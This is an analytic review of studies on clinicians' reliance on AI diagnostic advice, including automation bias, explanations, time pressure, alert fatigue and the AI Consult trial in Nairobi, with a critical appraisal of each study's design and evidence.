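Chanda and colleagues tested cited sources as a different kind of justification. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers a question about skin disease. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

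The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the CORA software. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. They adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong. They weren't simply deferring to the software, since they kept 31 of their 48 right answers (64.6%) when it was wrong, but they still gave up the other 17.

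Both rates varied greatly with whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when at least one source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but almost never when no source did.

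The study doesn't establish that apparent support caused the physicians to switch, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign it at random. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and someone who already doubted her own answer may have been readier to find support for CORA's. The researchers told them to judge support separately from correctness, but that is hard to do. No group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study also can't show whether citations did more good than harm.

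Relying on apparent support was also sensible on average. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians found at least one supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Someone who is right about 71% of the time on her own would usually gain by accepting an answer with good support. But some answers that appear well supported are wrong, and she can't tell them from the right ones by their apparent support. A quotation that covers most of a claim but omits one detail could easily make a wrong answer look supported.

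### What happens when the advice is wrong

Several other experiments show how much wrong advice can harm decisions, although they didn't vary the explanation. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and 75 minutes to diagnose them. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

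The physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. Three of the six recommendations were the same for everyone, so if the loss occurred only on the other three, it might have been about 28 points on those. Accuracy for the top diagnosis was also lower with some wrong advice, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

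This is good evidence that the quality of the advice affected the physicians' decisions, even though they didn't have to look at it. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so some of the loss may have occurred because physicians lacked the other group's correct advice, rather than because the errors misled them.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) studied 20 radiology residents in a breast imaging simulation. The residents read 15 invented reports, each with a cancer risk estimate and a short interpretation. Each report had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with a wrong estimate, usually off by about 40 percentage points or more. The researchers balanced the versions so that nobody saw the same case twice.

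When the estimates were wrong, the ten residents in their first three years chose the right management in 45.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when the estimates were right. For malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The accuracy of the ten senior residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%).

The junior residents were somewhat suspicious of the wrong estimates. Their median confidence was 3 out of 5 for the wrong estimates and 4 for the right ones, while the senior residents gave the wrong ones a 1. The juniors may have sensed a problem without knowing enough to reject the estimate. This study also lacked a group without AI, and it used only text cases, so it didn't test whether residents could have checked the estimate against an image.

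*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of explanations for a conventional model that used structured data, rather than a language model. Ten clinicians in Pavia each reviewed ten patients with COVID-19 and predictions of whether they needed to go to hospital. For each patient, the clinicians saw three kinds of explanation, including Shapley-based attributions. They knew that some predictions were wrong. Half of the predictions were wrong, but the clinicians agreed with 86% overall. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

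The study's design can't support the conclusion that explanations make clinicians too trusting. The study had no group without explanations, and no clinician recorded a decision before seeing the prediction. The study also counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what doctors had actually done during the pandemic, but another reasonable doctor might have admitted a patient whom the hospital sent home. Bergomi and colleagues acknowledge that the wrongly predicted cases seemed harder and may have been borderline.

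Two experiments from 2023, before these trials, showed that wrong suggestions could mislead clinicians. Neither used a language model. Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions sharply reduced readers' accuracy in reading mammograms. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence of harm in practice. Jabbour and colleagues tested systematically biased recommendations with and without visual explanations. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and the explanations did not remove the effect.

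*AI Consilium* also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they saw, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

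### What researchers have tried against over-reliance

One remedy is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's. Liu, Han and colleagues describe a training framework that requires residents to do this. Clinicians can then compare the model's suggestion with their own first answer, and it is clear when they have changed their minds.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 70 American physicians to test whether it matters if they consult a language model before or after answering. One group consulted a customised version of GPT-4 from the start of each case. The other group first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The system gave its own assessment, then summarised where it agreed and disagreed with the physician and commented on each point.

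Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's output scored 75%, and 82% after seeing it. Those who saw the AI's output first scored 85%, and the 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect a patient, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

This is weak evidence that deciding first fails to protect against errors. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so a physician who was slow to change her mind would usually score lower as a result. Everett and colleagues didn't insert wrong suggestions or report separately what happened when the system was wrong. In the group that answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so some physicians made their answers worse after consulting the system.

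In the same trial, the researchers instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. When it doesn't, it may repeat the physician's mistake instead of giving an independent second opinion. Software could prevent this by getting the AI's assessment before sending it the physician's answer.

The physicians in the dermatology study also decided first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. They might have given up more if they had seen CORA's answer first, but the study had no such group for comparison.

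The second remedy is to show evidence against the suggestion. In Le and colleagues' early test of Miller's approach, participants made better decisions but rejected slightly more good advice. The summary in Everett and colleagues' trial included criticism of both the physician's assessment and the AI's. However, both groups could see it, and their scores for evidence for and against each diagnosis were almost the same. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the criticism from the effect of a second opinion. Neither experiment shows that contrary evidence helps clinicians reject more of a language model's wrong diagnoses.

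The evidence that training helps is also incomplete. All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial with the same limitation, since all 60 participants had taken a course.

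Clinical training may matter more than explanations. In the breast-imaging simulation, the senior residents resisted wrong estimates that misled many of the juniors. The senior residents also had more general experience, which may have protected them rather than their rotation in breast imaging. A hospital can't quickly give junior doctors that experience, but it could require a senior colleague's review before they act on a risky suggestion.

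A warning about individual suggestions is the remedy with the clearest result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For three of the cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, this group saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average rating from three other language models.

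Physicians given the benchmark figure and the traffic-light rating scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A traffic-light rating can help without explaining the diagnosis, because it shows the doctor which suggestions deserve attention. But Qazi and colleagues gave both additions to the same group, so it isn't clear which of them helped. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, followed more right advice, or both.

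The traffic light depends on the other models recognising the error. They can probably do this more easily when a researcher has inserted the error into ChatGPT's recommendation than when ChatGPT made it unaided. If all the models share a mistake, a green light could make the doctor less careful than no light. A fair test would use errors that a current model had made on its own and report separately how physicians responded to wrong suggestions with a green light.

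### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree about how easily wrong advice misleads clinicians, but they also measured different things.

| Study | Where the wrong suggestions came from | Clinician answered first | Tested with and without explanations | Response to wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4's own errors | No | Yes, but diagnoses also differed | Followed 30.4% with reasoning, 30.6% with plain output (explanation also wrong) |
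| Chanda and colleagues | CORA's own errors | Yes | No | Gave up 17 of 48 right answers |
| Qazi and colleagues (2025) | Errors inserted in 3 of 6 cases | Not required | No | Scored 14.0 points lower over all six cases |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Estimates altered in half of the assessments | No | No | Juniors' accuracy fell by 32 points, seniors' by 1.4 |
| Bergomi and colleagues | Wrong predictions selected for half of the cases | No | No | Agreed with at least 72% |

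The source of the errors probably affects the results. A model's own mistakes tend to occur in difficult cases, where the clinician may also be unsure or make the same mistake. A researcher can insert an error into an easy case, where a clinician should be more likely to notice it. Participants may also become more suspicious when half of the suggestions are wrong, as in several of these experiments, than they would be with a model that is usually right.

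Clinicians' starting accuracy also affects how often wrong advice can change a right answer. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that very few clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice. In this trial of difficult kidney cases, clinicians without AI included the correct diagnosis among their first three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% with AI. They therefore had few right answers to lose. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so most of the advice they received was also right. The dermatology physicians started at 70.8%, which left more right answers for wrong advice to overturn. A low number of harmful changes may therefore be weak evidence that clinicians resist wrong advice, unless the researchers also report how many such changes were possible.

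The studies also conflict on whether experience helps. In breast imaging, senior residents were much better at resisting wrong risk estimates, but in Pavia the more experienced clinicians agreed with the predictions more often. Neither pattern is certain, because one study had 20 participants and the other had ten. The tasks also differed. A resident who has completed a breast-imaging rotation can recognise from a written report that a mass is suspicious and a 15% risk must be wrong. In Pavia, a specialist had to judge from a table of data whether a patient she had never met needed a hospital bed, and more years of practice may not have helped her tell a wrong prediction from a borderline one.

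## What happens to checking when time is short

Physicians in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each. Few doctors can spend that long on one suggestion. With less time, a clinician may catch fewer errors and may give more weight to the software's answer because she has had no chance to work out her own.

### How long a check takes and how long clinicians have

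The closest clinical timing comes from *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with lung disease. The doctors read a patient's details for up to 90 seconds, then saw a chatbot's diagnosis with an explanation. They then took 88 to 106 seconds on average to reach a decision, depending on the format of the explanation. These times don't include opening a record or a guideline, because everything the doctors needed was on the screen.

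A thorough fact-check takes much longer. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* (Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers took between 10 and 60 minutes to assess each chatbot answer to a background question from a review of medical evidence. They compared the answer with the published review and searched PubMed, clinical reference works and other sources to check statements the review didn't cover. A doctor checking one claim would need less time, because the reviewers also rated how well the answers were organised and the questions were broader than most that come up in a clinic.

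In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) recorded an average of 329 seconds, or about five and a half minutes, for a simulated consultation without AI. The 88 to 106 seconds that Chu and colleagues measured would take up 27% to 32% of that time. The shortest of the fact-checks would last nearly twice as long as the whole consultation. Real consultations differ in length and usually include tasks that the simulation left out, such as prescribing.

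Emergencies leave even less time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated the treatment of badly injured children. Clinicians heard a spoken report of about 91 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide on five possible treatments, including a blood transfusion and brain surgery.

### Time limits and the clinician's own judgement

A clinician who can't consult a source has to check a suggestion against her own diagnosis, which may be less accurate when she is in a hurry. In *The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025), 24 Italian residents in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 60 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases without using AI. They got 73.2% right on the 40 questions without a time limit and 49.6% on the 20 with one.

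This comparison exaggerates the effect of time, because the timed questions were different and probably harder. Eight language models answered the same questions, and their accuracy also fell, from 76.9% to 67.5%. Martinelli and colleagues adjusted for difficulty by multiplying the residents' timed score by 1.139, the ratio of the models' two scores. This gives 56.5%, which reduces the fall from 23.6 points to 16.7. The adjustment assumes that harder questions affect residents and models equally, which may not be true.

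Even so, a resident who is right about half the time often won't be able to tell whether a suggestion is wrong. She also has more reason to follow it, because the models were right more often than the residents on the timed questions. By Fok and Weld's standard, a person should follow either the model or their own judgment, whichever is more likely to be right. Relying more on the model under time pressure therefore isn't always a mistake.

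### How much weight clinicians give to advice

The best direct test of time pressure is a pathology study of an image model, not a language model. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task while seeing the model's estimate, its cell markings and an explanation based on example images. In both rounds, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images.

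Researchers often measure reliance on numerical advice with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the software suggests 40%, and she settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5, because she moved half of the way. Rosbach and colleagues reported a normalised version that always lies between 0 and 1:

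normalised weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The two versions agree when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, but not otherwise. The table shows this for a first estimate of 20% and advice of 40%.

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
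| 45% | 1.25 | 0.83 |

The average normalised weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. A pathologist who started 20 points from the advice would move 10.8 points towards it instead of 9.6. More experienced participants relied less on the advice, and the countdown's effect was about as large as the difference between neighbouring groups on a four-step scale of professional experience.

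Some of the increase may not reflect reliance. A pathologist who ignores the software may still estimate 20% one day and 25% two weeks later. If the advice was 40%, her normalised weight would be 5 ÷ (15 + 5) = 0.25. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which would raise the average in the timed condition. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI, so they couldn't subtract this variation.

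They also counted how often wrong advice turned a right judgement into a wrong one. A judgement was right if the estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (7%) both with and without the countdown. The average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each group and widely varying errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

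The software still helped overall. The countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without the software, and from 11.7 to 12.2 points with it. Participants' own estimates got worse when they had to hurry, so giving the software slightly more weight was reasonable on average. The danger is that they couldn't fully disregard bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that inaccurate predictions still influenced the final estimates, though less than accurate ones did.

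### Recommendations in a simulated emergency

The trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues compared ways of supporting clinicians who have very little time. Time was short in every condition, so the experiment can't show what extra time would have changed. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other clinicians each worked through 12 cases. They had no support in three cases, and in another three a display summarised the patient's findings as the spoken report went on. In the other six, the same display also gave a recommendation at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

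The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), so it isn't clear whether the summary helped by itself. There was also no clear difference between the two kinds of support, and neither slowed decisions.

The recommendations probably don't account for the whole improvement. In about a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. When a correct recommendation appeared, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times and kept a wrong answer 51 times. Answers that clinicians settled on during the spoken report were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% in cases with information alone, even though the displays were identical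 until the report ended. The few switches explain only a small part of this gap.

Wrong recommendations did little visible harm. Clinicians saw one in 71 decisions and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in two of them. When they had not yet answered before seeing a wrong recommendation, they chose wrongly six times and correctly six times. In about half of all decisions, clinicians gave a first answer before hearing any findings from the physical examination, and they changed only 11% of their first answers. Deciding early and rarely changing their answers protected them from bad advice but also made good advice less useful.

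### Suggestions that arrive during a consultation

Cusacovich and colleagues tested a language-model system that listened as doctor and patient talked and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, questions to ask and examinations to consider. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 voice consultations with simulated patients, and a computer randomly selected which consultations would have the system's support. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. They also told the doctors not to use any other reference source, so the doctors could check a suggestion only against what they knew and what the patient told them.

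The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's first three in 74.6% of consultations with the system, compared with 62.3% without it. Consultations with the system lasted 35 seconds longer on average. Doctors in the lung-disease experiment took much longer than that to review a suggestion, though doctors in these consultations may have read some of the text while the patient was speaking.

The trial also had a control for over-reliance. The system generated suggestions in every consultation but hid them in the unassisted ones, so the researchers could see how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without having seen it. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations with visible suggestions and 38.8% with hidden ones, after statistical adjustment. More than two thirds of the agreement with wrong suggestions might therefore have happened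 anyway. The remaining 17 percentage points may reflect over-reliance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8, so the true effect could be zero or very large.

Doctors seemed to gain most from the system on the hardest cases and did slightly worse with it on the easiest ones. But the researchers defined a hard case as one that doctors often got wrong without AI. A case could therefore count as hard just because the unassisted doctors happened to do badly on it, and the assisted doctors would then tend to do better on it even if the system had no effect. The researchers also have a conflict of interest, since their affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the system.

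None of this isolates the effect of time pressure, because the doctors had no time limit. The benefit of AI appeared smaller when a doctor had completed more consultations in the previous two hours, but this could be due to chance.

### Faster formats and more detailed evidence

Chu and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the same kind of explanation. They made the chatbot wrong more often in half of the blocks of cases. Mental load is the participants' own rating, and trust is on a five-point scale.

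| Format | Seconds per case, more reliable chatbot | Seconds per case, less reliable chatbot | Correct diagnoses | Mental load | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 79 | 107 | 97.3% | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Flowchart | 99 | 113 | 95.5% | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Table | 85 | 91 | 96.8% | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Highlighted text | 87 | 96 | 96.4% | 7.9 | 4.2 |

Format clearly affected time and mental load, but the researchers detected no effect on accuracy. Such an effect would have been very hard to detect because the doctors chose from three diagnoses and were right more than 95% of the time with every format. The most popular format, highlighted text, was neither the quickest nor the least demanding.

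With the less reliable chatbot, doctors took 28 seconds longer over decision trees but only 6 seconds longer over tables. Chu and colleagues suggest that the extra time may reflect more checking. If so, tables may make checking more efficient or may fail to prompt it, and the accuracy figures are too close to show which. A hospital that chose a format because clinicians finished sooner might therefore choose the one they checked least.

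More detailed evidence doesn't necessarily lead to more correction either. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that divides a language model's answer into claims and matches each one with evidence from scientific papers. It marks unsupported claims and lists relevant claims that appear in the papers but not in the answer. Twenty-six NASA researchers, none working as clinicians, used it to edit model-written text. They also did a similar task with ordinary source links, and were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each.

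Participants trusted the model less after using the detailed interface (3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.2). But they kept about as much of its draft as they did with ordinary links (the similarity between the draft and their final version was 0.75, compared with 0.73). They also found the detailed interface harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think that limited time and the effort of learning a new interface kept people from acting on their doubts. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the time available. Their measure also counts changed words, not corrected errors, so someone who checked every claim and found the draft accurate would change nothing and appear to rely on it completely.

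### Why a hurried check may miss errors

Researchers have usually measured reading time together with decision time. In the lung-disease experiment, changing only the format shifted the average time by up to 17 seconds. Longer outputs should also take longer to read. At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for ordinary prose, the 209-word lists in the radiology trial would take 52 seconds and the 63-word plain outputs 16 seconds.

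It takes extra time to open the patient's record or a source, for instance to confirm that the breathless woman isn't taking an anticoagulant, but none of these experiments measured how much. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier research in which emergency physicians worried that they wouldn't have time to engage with medical literature, but that concern isn't evidence of how long the task takes. Hospitals could measure this time by recording when clinicians open a linked note and when they return to the suggestion.

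Leaving the suggestion also adds to what the doctor must remember. If a nurse interrupts with a question about another patient, the doctor may come back unsure which drugs she has already checked. This is still untested for checks of AI output. The closest evidence comes from an experiment described in *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient under high stress. They still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but they communicated less well and remembered less about the case. The experiment varied stress, not interruptions.

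Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments on anchoring under time limits, with participants who weren't experts in the task. In one, participants saw a prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from it when it was wrong. In the other, participants decided before they saw a recommendation, and those with more time were more willing to change their minds and accept it. A doctor in a hurry may therefore stick with whichever diagnosis came first, the software's or her own.

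An explanation that leaves out a finding, such as the lactate of 4.1, can lead to errors of omission because nothing on the screen points to the finding. People probably stop looking for missing information when they are short of time, but these experiments didn't test this. Hou and colleagues cite research in which people who monitored an automated system noticed its failures more slowly than people who did the task themselves. The interface for the NASA researchers displayed omissions, but the main results don't show whether participants added the missing claims to their text.

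### Designs for a quick check

Showing a single decisive finding with its value and time, such as "lactate 4.1 at 06:40, up from 1.6 at 22:10", can shorten a check. A nurse can compare this with the laboratory screen in seconds. The time is useful because a result from before treatment may no longer describe the patient. After interviewing nine emergency physicians, Mastrianni and colleagues similarly concluded that a display should highlight abnormal values, show how they have changed and be concise. Their information display followed these principles, but the experiment did not show whether it improved decisions by itself.

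A short check can be worthwhile even if it catches a smaller share of errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor receives 12 suggestions, 10% of which are wrong, and has three minutes in total to check them. If a 90-second check catches 60% of errors, she can check two suggestions and will catch 0.12 errors on average. If a 15-second check catches only 30%, she can check all 12 and will catch 0.36. The longer check could still prevent more harm if she used it for the two most dangerous suggestions.

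The software could display the wrong finding. Displaying a single supportive finding, such as the breathless woman's swollen calf, would also encourage settling for one confirming cue, a habit that Rahdari and colleagues observed. Displaying the result that could settle the question would be more useful, as would stating that nobody has ordered the test, for example "no scan of the lung arteries in the record". An ordinary program could produce that line by searching the list of completed scans, so it wouldn't depend on the model identifying the test.

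Putting detail behind a link keeps the first screen short. This suits a clinician who wants to examine one surprising suggestion, and half of the Australian intensive-care staff wanted explanations to be optional. But a clinician has to suspect an error before she opens the link, and a convincing summary gives her little reason to suspect one. In the lung-disease experiment, doctors pressed a button to open the explanation, but the researchers had told them to read it, so the results don't show how many would have opened it unprompted on a busy day. Safety-critical details, such as a contraindication, shouldn't be behind a link.

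A bedside display can leave out the model's past performance, because a doctor can do little with that information in the middle of a resuscitation. When Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians about what an emergency system should communicate, 17 chose the recommended treatment and 15 chose the patient information behind it, but only three chose the model's past performance. A hospital still needs that information when it decides whether to buy the system and which patients to use it for.

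Designers must also decide when a suggestion should appear. Asking clinicians to answer before they see it takes time. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which non-experts under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation first. In an emergency, an early recommendation may also be based on incomplete findings, while a late one may come after the team has acted. A radiology system can avoid part of this problem by preparing its output before the doctor opens the scan. Software for a clinic could similarly check quotations and list missing tests the night before.

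The simulated consultations suggest that the check could also be a question for the patient. If the software suggests an embolism, it can prompt the doctor to ask about chest pain or coughing up blood while the patient is still in the room. The answer is new information that doesn't come from the model, and collecting it is part of the consultation anyway. However, the Spanish trial tested these prompts together with the suggested diagnoses, so it can't show whether the questions helped doctors notice wrong suggestions.

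## What is known from systems in use

Clinicians in an experiment know that researchers are testing them. In routine care they may see hundreds of outputs a week, and their response to each one depends partly on whether earlier ones were useful. Hospitals' longest experience with repeated outputs like these comes from alerts.

### Alert fatigue and the Epic sepsis model

Studies of prescribing software have generally found that clinicians override between about half and more than 90% of drug-safety alerts, meaning they dismiss the alert and carry on as planned. Many of these overrides are sensible. For example, a doctor who sees an alert about prescribing warfarin with an antibiotic may already have arranged extra clotting tests. But after many irrelevant alerts, clinicians pay less attention to all of them, including the important ones. This is called alert fatigue, and researchers can't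 distinguish it from good judgement using the override rate alone.

The best-known example of excessive alerting is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, a company whose electronic records many hospitals use. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) summarises an independent validation in Michigan, published in 2021, when hospitals already used the model widely. The model's AUC was about 0.63, where guessing would give 0.50, and it produced about 109 alerts for each true case. A nurse who spent five minutes on each alert would need about nine hours to find one patient with sepsis. The figure depends on how alerts are counted. A patient whose score stays high all night can set off many alerts, so the nurse would have fewer than 109 different patients to assess.

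Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. The 2021 figures are from the first version only, so they aren't evidence that the second performs as badly, but they are a good reason for a hospital to test it on its own patients.

TREWS, another American sepsis alert, did better in a prospective evaluation at five hospitals. Papareddy and colleagues give it an AUC of 0.88 and a positive predictive value of about 27%, or roughly one true case in four alerts. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, report that doctors' first antibiotic orders came a median of 1.85 hours sooner in association with its use. However, the evaluation had no group without TREWS, and the benefit was linked to clinicians confirming the alert within three hours. Clinicians may confirm an alert fastest when sepsis is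 obvious, and they would probably treat those patients early anyway. (The live test of COMPOSER-LLM can't help here, because no nurse saw its alerts.)

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The most detailed evidence about a language model in routine care comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called AI Consult that reviews each visit while the clinical officer is typing. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, and OpenAI funded the study.

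In the tool's first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version runs automatically whenever the clinician leaves an important field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications. It sends the record as it stands to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a rationale and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can choose to open. Red is for serious concerns and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her original decision.

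Penda revised the check many times to make it usable. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early prompts produced too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, which could produce another red alert. Penda also added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

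From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly selected half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. The table covers the main period, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

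| Type of error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

Part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The raters saw only the record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who examined a patient just as well but wrote less could have received a worse rating. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

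The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How clinicians responded to the warnings

Penda measured response mainly by the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. It could calculate this for the comparison group too, because the software ran there without showing its output. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the warnings were having little effect. Penda then made the software faster, told clinicians how they ranked among their peers, and had colleagues coach them. The share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

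Clinicians began to respond to the red alerts, but the evidence doesn't show how. The model has access only to the record, so a clinician might clear a red alert by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence to the notes. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians' first entries triggered fewer red alerts over time, which they interpret as learning. The physicians' ratings partly support this interpretation, but clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. A manager who rewards a low share of visits with red alerts also encourages clinicians to agree with the tool, even when it is wrong.

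Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For tests, error rates did not clearly differ by colour. A clinician who took the green tick as approval of her treatment would have been wrong about a third of the time, by those physicians' standards.

In a later randomised trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026). The panel considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. It also judged whether the clinician's response was justified. The table uses the counts in the trial's diagram of these decisions.

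| Clinician's response to the advice | Alerts | Response justified, according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

On this evidence, ignoring good advice was a bigger problem among clinicians at Penda than accepting bad advice. Many experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions would lead us to expect the opposite, but they contained far more wrong advice. The panel may also have been too strict, because a clinician who followed only part of the advice might have known, but not recorded, that the patient couldn't afford a test or had already tried a drug. The 195 alerts that clinicians followed fully include an unknown number that they accepted without checking.

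Each alert came with a rationale, but neither study compared alerts with and without one, so the studies can't show whether the rationales helped clinicians decide which warnings to follow. One clinician complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management", which would make any single rationale harder to trust.

### Better records without clearly better outcomes

The trial mainly tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. It randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it.

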